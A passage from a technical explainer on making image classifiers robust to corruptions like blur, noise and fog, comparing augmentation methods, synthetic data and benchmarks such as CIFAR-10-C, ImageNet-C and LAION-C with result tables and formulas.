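| Blur | Helps (+5.3) | Helps (+6.8) | Helps (+11.3) | Helps |
| Pixelation and JPEG compression | Helps (+13.7) | Helps (+8.7) | Neutral (−0.6) | Helps |
| Elastic transformation | Neutral (−1.7) | Harms (−4.3) | Neutral (+1.3) | Helps |
| Snow and brightness | Neutral (+0.4) | Harms (−5.2) | Helps (+2.9) | No improvement |
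| Fog and contrast | Harms (−21.6) | Harms (−11.3) | Helps (+8.8) | No improvement |

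## Which combinations of augmentations work best?

No single training method in the table above helps with every type of corruption, so the best results on CIFAR-10-C come from combinations. In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues reached 93.54% accuracy on corrupted images and 97.01% on clean ones by combining generated images, textures taken from paintings, TrivialAugment, erased patches and noise. TrivialAugment, erased patches and noise need the least computation, and together they reached 91.71% on corrupted images. Generated images alone raised clean and corrupted accuracy equally, so the gap stayed at 23 points.

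### How AugMix works

A long sequence of random alterations gives varied training images, but it soon makes them unrecognisable. AugMix gets its variety from several short sequences and averages the results. For each photograph $x$, the program of Hendrycks and colleagues does the following:

1. It draws three random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1. With the default setting, every such split is equally likely.
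2. For each weight, it builds a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shearing or posterising, and applies the chain to the original photograph.
3. It adds up the three altered images, each multiplied by its weight.
4. It draws a random number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blends the result with the original:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

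On average, the original makes up half of the final image and each chain a sixth.

AugMix also changes the training penalty. The program makes two mixed images from each photograph, and the network gives class probabilities $p$ for the original and $p'$ and $p''$ for the two mixtures. If $M$ is the average of the three, training minimises

$$\ell(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}, \qquad \text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[p'\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[p''\,\|\,M]\big)$$

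where $\text{KL}[p\,\|\,M] = \sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/M_k)$ measures how far $p$ is from the average. The second term is the consistency loss, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the three answers agree. With two classes, if the network gives "ship" a probability of 90% for the original and one mixture but 30% for the other mixture, it is about 0.19. Three identical wrong answers would also make it zero, so the ordinary penalty on the original photograph is still necessary.

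Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each part adds with a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training | Error rate on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 26.9% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% |
| One random chain and the consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% |
| Mixed chains and the consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% |

The random chains account for 9.9 points of the 15.7-point drop in error on corrupted images. Mixing accounts for another 3.5 to 3.9 points and the consistency loss for about 2. The error rate on clean images also fell slightly, from 5.2% to 4.9%, and the gap between clean and corrupted images shrank from 21.7 points to 6.3. Variety seems to matter more than tuning. AutoAugment, whose policy comes from a search that takes a lot of compute, had an error rate of 23.9% on corrupted images after the researchers removed operations that overlap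 with the test corruptions.

### Noise, adversarial training and frequency experts

In 2020 and 2021, three groups tried more targeted methods. Rusak, Schott and colleagues revisited Gaussian noise, which had given mixed results in earlier work, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). They continued training an ImageNet ResNet-50 with noise added to half of every batch, and varied the strength of the noise. A standard deviation of 0.5 worked best, which is very heavy noise for pixel values from 0 to 1.

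They also trained a second network to generate the noise that confused the classifier most, while the classifier learned to withstand it. A fifth of each batch used noise from previous versions of the generator, so that the classifier wouldn't forget how to handle it. Without this earlier noise, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell by about two points.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
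|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Generated noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

On the full benchmark, Gaussian noise gains 10.2 points and AugMix gains 9.1. Without the noise corruptions, Gaussian noise gains only 4.8 points, while AugMix still gains 8.1. AugMix may also benefit slightly from resembling a test corruption, because Rusak and colleagues point out that posterising, one of its operations, looks similar to JPEG compression.

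*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, by Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, has the best like-for-like comparison for CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 with each method and tuned the method's strength. Adding Gaussian noise to every training image gave 80.5% accuracy on corrupted images, while adding it to only half of them gave 85.0%. The network trained only on noisy images had adapted to one strength of noise, and its loss was higher on images with either less or more noise.

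The reason is geometric. Gaussian noise of a fixed strength almost always has nearly the same total length, about 2.8 for a standard deviation of 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 image. The noisy copies of a photograph therefore lie on a thin shell around it, and training on them guarantees little about the space inside. Adversarial training instead minimises the worst penalty anywhere within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the photograph:

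$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Whether this helps depends on $\varepsilon$, the limit on how much the image can change. With a limit of 1/255 on the change to each pixel value, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 74.5% to 82.7%. With the usual limit of 8/255, it was 73.8%, slightly worse than standard training. Limiting the total length of the change to 0.1 instead worked a little better than the 1/255 limit, with 83.4% accuracy, even though typical corruptions change an image by about ten times that much.

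Kireev and colleagues also developed a version of adversarial training that disturbs the features inside the network as well as the pixels. Alone, it reached 84.1% accuracy, 9.5 points above standard training. Adding it to AugMix with the consistency loss raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6%, so most of its benefit overlaps with AugMix's. Adversarial training also transfers poorly to larger images. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, adversarial training with a limit on the total change added 0.9 points, while adding noise to half of the images added 7.7.

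Both methods mainly help with fine-detail corruptions, and training on noise reduces accuracy in fog. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) therefore trained two networks, both starting from AugMix training, and averaged their predictions. One network specialised in high frequencies and was trained on Gaussian noise and blur, while the other specialised in low frequencies and was trained on contrast changes.

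The high-frequency network also had an extra penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring values in the output of its first layer. If $a_{r,k}$ is the value in row $r$ and column $k$ of one feature map, the penalty adds up how much each value differs from its neighbours below and to the right:

$$\sum_{r,k} \Big( \big|a_{r,k} - a_{r+1,k}\big| + \big|a_{r,k} - a_{r,k+1}\big| \Big)$$

The table shows error rates for pairs of ResNet-18 networks on the 100-class ImageNet.

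| Pair of networks | Clean error | Corrupted error |
|---|---|---|
| Both with AugMix only | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Both with noise, blur and contrast added | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| One with noise and blur, one with contrast | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| The same, with the first-layer penalty | 11.7% | 25.9% |

Dividing the augmentations between two specialists lowered the corrupted error by only 0.6 points compared with two generalists. The first-layer penalty lowered it by another 2.5 points, and the added augmentations by about ten. Part of that ten-point gain comes from training on Gaussian noise and contrast, which are also test corruptions. Two networks take twice as long as one to classify an image.

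### Do generated images close the gap?

Siedel and colleagues ran the nearest available test of unlimited in-distribution data. They used a million small images from a diffusion model trained to imitate the CIFAR training photographs. A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They replaced some of the photographs with generated images in each training pass, so the number of images per pass stayed the same. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for training without generated images and the second is for training with them. TinyImageNet is a 200-class collection of small ImageNet images.

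| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Corruption gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.61% → 95.81% | 71.55% → 72.76% | 23.1 → 23.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.43% → 80.26% | 48.11% → 51.09% | 29.3 → 29.2 points |
| TinyImageNet | 61.95% → 73.37% | 24.67% → 33.43% | 37.3 → 39.9 points |

On CIFAR-10, the generated images removed 22% of the errors on clean images but only 4% of those on corrupted ones. TrivialAugment raised accuracy on corrupted images by 15.6 points using only the original photographs.

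This result supports the main finding of Geiping and colleagues and avoids the change of data source that complicated their experiment. Its own weakness is that a generative model trained on 50,000 photographs cannot produce everything that a million new photographs would contain. Siedel and colleagues also note that generated pictures still look slightly different from real ones.

The result is less clear on CIFAR-10-C-bar, the benchmark of unfamiliar corruptions, where generated images raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.83% and narrowed the gap by about three points. Mixup averages two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Combining the two also helped much more on this benchmark than on CIFAR-10-C, as random erasing did. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C-bar may depend more on how well a network classifies images in general.

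### Adding the textures of paintings

Style transfer redraws a picture with the colours and textures of another while keeping its shapes. Siedel and colleagues used a network to turn the picture and a painting into maps of features, $c$ and $s$. They then gave each map of the picture the average and spread of the corresponding map of the painting:

$$\text{AdaIN}(c,s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

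Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a map. A second network turns the adjusted features back into an image. The paintings came from a set of 1,000, so the same ship image could have different textures in different passes through the data.

The full pipeline mixes photographs with generated images, applies style transfer to some of each, and adds TrivialAugment. On CIFAR, photographs can receive both style transfer and TrivialAugment, while each generated image receives only one of them. Stylising generated images makes them less realistic. A standard measure of their distance from real CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 2.5 with none stylised to 52.0 with all stylised. The stylised images were still more useful for training, perhaps because random textures stop a network from learning the generator's flawed textures.

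The effect of each part is clearest on CIFAR-100-C, where the figures below are accuracies over all 19 corruptions.

| Augmentation | Without generated images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 48.84% | 51.96% |
| Style transfer | 62.27% | 63.69% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.87% | 67.10% |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 70.10% | 71.56% |

Generated images add between 1.2 and 3.1 points. Style transfer adds 13.4 points by itself and 4.2 on top of TrivialAugment. Nearly all of the improvement here therefore also comes from altering the existing photographs.

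On CIFAR-10, the full pipeline reached 91.35% on corrupted images, slightly less than the 91.71% from a simpler combination of TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise. Adding erasing and noise to the pipeline raised its accuracy to 92.41%, and training for 600 passes instead of 300 raised it to 93.54%. So generated and stylised images added about 0.7 points to the simpler combination, and longer training added 1.1. The 0.7-point difference is uncertain because Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs in the 300-pass comparison. They did not train the simpler combination for 600 passes, so longer training might have improved it too. The simpler combination is also faster to train, because style transfer raised the time per pass on CIFAR-100 from 18 seconds to 48.

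### What combines badly

Together, Mixup and CutMix lowered the full pipeline's corrupted accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 2.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on TinyImageNet, and clean accuracy fell too. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues similarly found that applying AugMix on top of Mixup raised the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suspect that too much blending can make an image resemble a different class.

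AugMix's consistency loss also added little to the pipeline, although it triples the number of images the network processes. Corrupted accuracy rose by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but fell by 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 on TinyImageNet. The pipeline had already almost eliminated overfitting, which may have left the loss with little to correct.

Both ingredients can work in some combinations. NoisyMix, an earlier method that combines AugMix, AugMix's consistency loss and a noisy form of Mixup, reached 92.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in the same comparison.

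Adding a method can also help on one benchmark and not on another. *Suppress and Diversify*, a 2026 method by Yang and colleagues that selects stable filters in an early layer, lowered AugMix's mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1. But it raised the mCE on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.8 to 75.4 and reduced clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

### The results side by side

The table includes only CIFAR-10-C results, so it leaves out Rusak et al. and Saikia et al. Corrupted accuracy covers the 15 test corruptions at all severities unless the first column gives another number.

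| Training | Source | Network | Extra data | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Kireev and colleagues | ResNet-18 | None | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, total change limited | Kireev and colleagues | ResNet-18 | None | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half of the images | Kireev and colleagues | ResNet-18 | None | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | Kireev and colleagues | ResNet-18 | None | 95.0% | 88.6% |
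| AugMix with consistency loss | Hendrycks and colleagues | WideResNet-40-2 | None | 95.1% | 88.8% |
| Standard | Siedel and colleagues | WideResNet-28-4 | None | 94.61% | 71.55% |
| Generated images only | Siedel and colleagues | WideResNet-28-4 | 1 million generated images | 95.81% | 72.76% |
| TrivialAugment | Siedel and colleagues | WideResNet-28-4 | None | 96.83% | 87.10% |
| TrivialAugment, erasing and noise | Siedel and colleagues | WideResNet-28-4 | None | 96.83% | 91.71% |
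| NoisyMix | Siedel and colleagues | WideResNet-28-4 | None | 96.65% | 92.35% |
| Full pipeline, erasing and noise, 600 passes | Siedel and colleagues | WideResNet-28-4 | 1 million generated images, 1,000 paintings | 97.01% | 93.54% |
| New optimiser (19 corruptions) | *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) | ResNet-18 | None | – | 76.81% |
| Cleaning test images (5 corruptions) | *TARO* (2026) | WideResNet-70-16 | Diffusion model | – | 89.1% |

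Rows from the same source are the safest to compare, but even some of those comparisons are uneven. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so the score in that row partly reflects training on a corruption in the test, as well as generalisation. TrivialAugment normally changes contrast and brightness, which are also test corruptions and which AugMix leaves out. The style-transfer networks were trained on ImageNet, so using them brings in further outside data.

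The methods in the two 2026 rows act at different stages. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* changes only how training searches for parameters, favouring flat minima. This raised accuracy from 74.76% to 76.81%, with gains of about four points each on noise and blur and less than one on weather and digital corruptions. *TARO* uses a diffusion model to clean each test image before a network classifies it. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 45.6% to 92.0%, but accuracy on changed brightness fell from 93.8% to 91.3%. Its average covers only one type of noise and no blur, so it cannot be ranked against the others.

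### What to try first

**If the corruption is known**, the first step is to add it to the training images. The benchmark forbids this, but that rule has no purpose in a real application. The corrupted images should cover the expected range of strengths, and a good share of the training images should stay clean. Blurring 10% to 20% of the images gave most of the benefit, and adding noise to half of them worked better than adding it to all. A more elaborate method may then help a little. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) reports 88.77% accuracy under strong Gaussian noise on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 87.48% for ordinary supervised training.

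**If only the family is known**, training on several members of that family is better than training on one, in addition to a broad augmentation such as TrivialAugment. Training on a different family may not help. When Gao and colleagues trained vision transformers on noisy images, accuracy on blurred images hardly changed. For fog, frost and changed brightness, changing the contrast of training images is a sensible start. In experiments by Saikia and colleagues, this improved accuracy on all three without increasing the clean error.

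The best kind of noise may depend on the network. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) found that impulse noise worked better with convolutional networks and Gaussian noise with vision transformers. They added noise to every image, but only in one pass out of five. Their best results came from combining this schedule with other augmentations.

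**If the corruption is unknown**, the simplest starting point is TrivialAugment with flips and crops, followed by random erasing and noise on patches of the image. On CIFAR-10, this combination raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and corrupted accuracy by 20.2. Adding style transfer and generated images is worth the extra computation mainly on harder datasets. On TinyImageNet, the combination that included both reached 49.26% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 40.33% for the simpler one.

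## What does a smaller gap on a corruption benchmark prove?

A smaller gap proves only that a model's accuracy on corrupted images is closer to its accuracy on clean ones. The model may have become worse overall, improved on only a few corruptions, or been trained on the same kinds of corruption. Researchers need other tests, including new corruptions and real photographs, to find out whether it is accurate on unfamiliar images. On those tests, augmentation works better in some cases and extra data in others.

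### The gap can shrink while the model gets worse

A network with a smaller gap can still be less accurate on both clean and corrupted images. For example, a network with an accuracy of 90% on clean images and 73% on corrupted ones has a gap of 17 points, while one with 95% and 75% has a gap of 20. The second network is the better choice regardless of how many of the images it classifies are corrupted, because it makes fewer mistakes on both kinds.

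Even if we divide the gap by clean accuracy, the second network still looks more robust, at 19% against 21%. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly warned, when they introduced relative corruption error, that a classifier can lose less accuracy under corruption than another and still make more errors on corrupted images.

This happens with real networks too. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested nine versions of a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions (such as paintings, toys and embroideries) of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Adversarial training produced the smallest gap between the two error rates, 43.5 points, compared with 56.0 for standard training. But the adversarially trained network had the highest error rate of the nine on both tests. It misclassified 25.1% of the photographs and 68.6% of the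 renditions, while the standard network misclassified 7.9% and 63.9%.

Even when both accuracies rise, only effective robustness shows whether a network does better on corrupted images than its higher clean accuracy would predict.

### An average can hide a narrow gain

An augmentation that adds 20 points on each of the four blurs in CIFAR-10-C and nothing on the other 11 corruptions raises the average over all 15 by 5.3 points. Readers who see only the average cannot tell this from a gain of about 5.3 points on every corruption, which would be much better evidence of general robustness.

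The preprint of *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) reports that training a ResNet-50 with speckle noise lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 68.3. The benchmark's rules allow this training, but nearly three quarters of the improvement came from the three noise corruptions. Their corruption errors fell by about 31 points on average, compared with about three for the other 12 corruptions.

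The usual average also gives every corruption the same weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness instead weights each corruption by its approximate frequency in the real world. If $g_c$ is the gain on corruption $c$ and $P(c)$ is the share of corrupted images that have it, the useful gain is $\sum_c P(c)\,g_c$. For the blur augmentation above, this is 20 points if blur is the only corruption a user faces and zero if fog is.

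### The corruption may not be new to the model

ImageNet-C was a reasonable test of how models handle unfamiliar images when networks learned only from ImageNet's selected photographs. Many models now learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. The search easily found similar pictures for all four of its corruption families, including blurred photographs and images with compression damage. A model trained on this collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen similar corruptions.

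Li and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, LAION-C, from six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. The table describes each distortion and gives EVA's accuracy on it, averaged over five intensities. EVA is a very large vision transformer and had the best overall score.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best model overall | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
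| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 48.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 70.8% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 97.2% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% |
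| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% |

The benchmark uses 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. Six distortions at five intensities make 131,040 images. Li and colleagues set the strongest intensity so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

To check that LAION-C was less familiar than ImageNet-C, they compared both with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A CLIP network turns each image into a list of features, and the distance between two collections is

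$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\,(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the features and $\Sigma$ their covariance, which describes how they vary together. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but it doesn't show that its distortions are absent from web data. FID compares whole collections, so a few thousand mosaics among hundreds of millions of pictures would hardly change the score. But Mintun and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that a small share of similar training images can be enough to prepare a network for a corruption.

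Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60%, while accuracy on LAION-C varied much more, from about 19% for an older convolutional network to 67.5% for EVA. Among the 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66. If there are no ties, the two benchmarks rank about 83% of pairs of these models in the same order. ImageNet-C results are therefore informative about how models handle unfamiliar distortions, but they cannot replace testing on those distortions.

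### What this means for claims about the quantity of data

Suppose a model trained on two billion web pictures beats an ImageNet model by 20 points on ImageNet-C. Blurred and noisy pictures in the web collection may have acted as augmentation, and the larger number of clean pictures may have helped too. We can't tell from the 20-point difference how much each contributed. A better experiment would compare models trained on two web collections of the same size, one without degraded pictures, and then vary the size of both collections.

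The LAION-C scores also give little support to the idea that more training data alone makes a model more robust. A medium-sized vision transformer that first trained on two billion LAION images reached 36.4%, while another that trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images, reached 47.1%. EVA, which first trained on about 30 million images by filling in hidden parts of them, scored ten points higher than a very large transformer that first trained on the two billion LAION images. These comparisons show that a model trained on far more data can be less robust, but not that more data is useless, because the models also differ in design and training method.

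The same problem affects ImageNet-R. In experiments by Basart and colleagues, first training a network on about a billion Instagram pictures lowered its error on renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram has many drawings and other artworks, which ImageNet's creators tried to exclude from their dataset. For a ResNet-50, first training on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as standard ImageNet, lowered the error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

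### Do the best models now see better than people?

Li and colleagues collected 11,400 answers from 19 participants in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 classes. Average human accuracy was 47.0%, and the best human results averaged 55.2%. EVA reached 67.5%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 54.1% and 50.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers on unfamiliar distortions.

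Here too, the average combines opposite results. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, the best human results average 64.0% and EVA 57.7%. On the other three distortions, EVA leads by 77.2% to 46.5%, so its whole advantage comes from those three. The "best human" figure takes the best result for each distortion, and each participant saw only two, so it combines results from several people.

Some of the models' success may come from the background. At the strongest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, but some models still name it correctly, perhaps from the water or grass around it. Models and people also tend to fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

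$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. A score of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The models scored roughly 0 to 0.4.

Other corruptions can give a different result. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected human data for 14 corruptions, with strengths ranging continuously from an intact image to one with no visible information. They found that networks were further behind people than earlier benchmarks had suggested. A claim that a model is more robust than people therefore applies only to the corruptions and strengths tested.

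### How much of the gap could any model close?

Part of the gap may exist because the corruption destroys information, which no training can restore. Training a network on the test corruption gives an estimate of this part, as Vasiljevic and colleagues did for defocus blur. Li and colleagues did the same for LAION-C. They took a vision transformer with 99.8% accuracy on clean images in the 16 classes and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. In the table, the part of the gap not recovered is 99.8% minus the accuracy after fine-tuning.

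| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 points | 19.2 points |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 points | 6.2 points |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 points | 10.0 points |
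| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 points | 32.4 points |

On average, practice recovered about 71% of the gap. The remaining 29% or so is an upper estimate of the lost information, because a better network or longer training might recover more. The estimate depends strongly on intensity. At the strongest level, practice raised accuracy on vertical lines from 19.4% to 90.0%, but on mosaics only from 14.7% to 47.7%.

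A human baseline measures how hard the images are for people who have not practised on the distortion. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) examined human answers to images under 65 combinations of distortion and strength. People did significantly better than chance in only 54 of them. In the other 11, a network that was also guessing would have a gap of nearly 90 points while doing no worse than people.

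Xu and colleagues use human accuracy to put different distortions on one scale. They convert accuracies to logits and calculate

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}} - \bar l_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

where $\bar l$ is the average over participants and $s$ is the spread of their results on undistorted images. A blur and a noise with the same $\Delta$ are about equally hard for people, whereas two corruptions at severity 3 of a benchmark may not be.

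Images that people fail to recognize may still contain enough information to classify them. The best human result on geometric shapes was 40.4%, but the transformer reached 89.8% after training. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves severity 5 out of its ImageNet-C tests because such strong damage often hides the object. That is reasonable for its purpose, but omitting severity 5 usually raises the average accuracy, so the result is not comparable with an average over all five severities. Reporting severity 5 separately keeps those images out of the other scores and still allows the comparison.

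### Current multimodal models still have blind spots

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from very large collections of pictures and text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. It used 133 settings, made up of 42 image alterations at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off. The questions came from MMBench, where answers mostly depend on the image, and the more difficult MMMU-Pro, where models can often answer without it.

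Saxena and colleagues first measured each model's accuracy without any image. The difference between its accuracy with clean images and without images is the visual gain. They then divided the loss from each alteration by this gain:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%$$

At 100%, the altered image is no more useful than no image. (This is a different measure from the relative corruption error of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which divides by AlexNet's gap.)

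On MMBench, Molmo2-8B was right 88.4% of the time with clean images, and its visual gain was 48.4 points. Its average relative corruption error was 4.4%, a loss of about 2.1 points. But it lost 33.9 points in the worst of the 133 settings, which a reader could not tell from the average alone.

A corruption's severity was a poor guide to how much it lowered the models' scores. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. Strong resampling and elastic distortion caused the largest drops. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, but this is not always a corruption in the CIFAR-10-C sense, because it can change the correct answer to a question about what is above or below something.

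A small gap can also mean that a model hardly uses the image. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% of questions correctly with clean images and 24.4% with no images. Its average accuracy on altered images was about half a point higher than on clean ones. With 532 questions, that difference is well within random error, and it is weak evidence of how well the model sees.

Model size did not reliably predict these failures. Qwen3-VL models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters each lost more than a tenth of their MMBench accuracy in 3.8% of the settings, while a 4-billion-parameter InternVL model did so in 9.8%. *BRUCE* (2026), which tests scientific questions under increasing corruption, found an InternVL model especially robust although it was much smaller than a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Clean accuracy can also be a poor guide to robustness. GPT-4.1 had one of the best clean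 scores on *BRUCE*'s chemistry questions, 21.74%, but depended heavily on seeing the complete image. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites another benchmark with 14 corruptions, on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

None of these studies varied the amount of training data while keeping the rest of the model the same, so they don't show how much web-scale training has helped. They show only that it has not removed the problem.

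### Do gains on artificial blur carry over to real photographs?

A program that blurs a sharp photograph imitates only part of what happens in a camera. To test whether gains on artificial blur carry over to real blur, Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for "blurry" together with names of ImageNet classes and collected 1,000 blurry photographs from 100 classes.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" also introduced an augmentation called DeepAugment. It passes each training image separately through two networks, one built to compress images and the other to increase their resolution. It randomly zeroes, reverses or otherwise disturbs some of each network's weights and internal signals, so the output shows the same object with strange colours, textures or edges. Training then uses the original images and both distorted sets.

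The table shows error rates for a ResNet-50 from the 2020 preprint. Artificial blur means the average over ImageNet-C's four blurs.

| Training | Artificial blur | Real blur | Gain on artificial blur | Gain on real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 58.7% | – | – |
| ImageNet-21K first, ten times the data | 59% | 54.8% | 6 points | 3.9 points |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 11 points | 4.3 points |
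| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 10 points | 4.5 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 20 points | 7.0 points |

Every method that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur, and combining both augmentations worked best on each. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a good stand-in for real corruptions. Their results support this more strongly for the direction of an effect than for its size. On real photographs, the augmentations kept only about 35% to 45% of their gain on artificial blur, while the extra data kept about two thirds.

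AugMix seems to help almost twice as much as ten times the data on artificial blur, but the two help almost equally on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, an error rate near 55% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference between 54.8% and 54.4% could be due to chance. A benchmark of artificial corruptions may therefore exaggerate the advantage of augmentation over more data.

The real photographs have no sharp versions for comparison, so they give an error rate but not a corruption gap. Some of the errors may come from poor light or unusual framing rather than blur. The test also does not measure performance under real noise, fog or compression.

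An augmentation that reduces errors on corrupted images may not help when the content of the images changes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from street photographs taken in North America. A standard ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on new North American photographs and 56.7% on photographs from France. AugMix lowered the French error rate only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.

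A claim about ordinary photographs needs a test on full-size images, because CIFAR-10-C's images are only 32 by 32 pixels and gains on them may not carry over. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an early draft of the benchmark paper, states that results on corrupted 32-by-32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. The draft gives no figures for this, and the 2019 paper replaced it. However, adversarial training, for example, helped much more on CIFAR-10-C than on larger images.

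### Augmentation against 1,000 times more labelled data

*The Many Faces of Robustness* also compares augmentation with a very large increase in data, using a ResNeXt-101 with about 88 million parameters for both. One version was first trained on roughly a billion Instagram pictures labeled with their hashtags, about 1,000 times as many pictures as in standard ImageNet. Another was trained only on ImageNet, with DeepAugment and AugMix. ImageNet-A, in the last row, consists of unmodified photographs that are difficult for a standard ResNet-50. All figures are from Basart and colleagues, and lower is better.

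| Test | Standard training | 1,000 times the data | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet, error rate | 20.7% | 17.8% | 20.1% |
| ImageNet-C, mCE | 66.7 | 51.7 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet-R, error rate | 57.5% | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| ImageNet-A, error rate | 89.8% | 54.6% | 88.5% |

On ImageNet-C, augmentation beat the extra data by 7.2 points of mCE. Geiping and colleagues likewise found that altered copies of existing images can be worth more than a much larger dataset. But the extra data also lowered the mCE by 15 points, and some of the added images were probably blurred or noisy.

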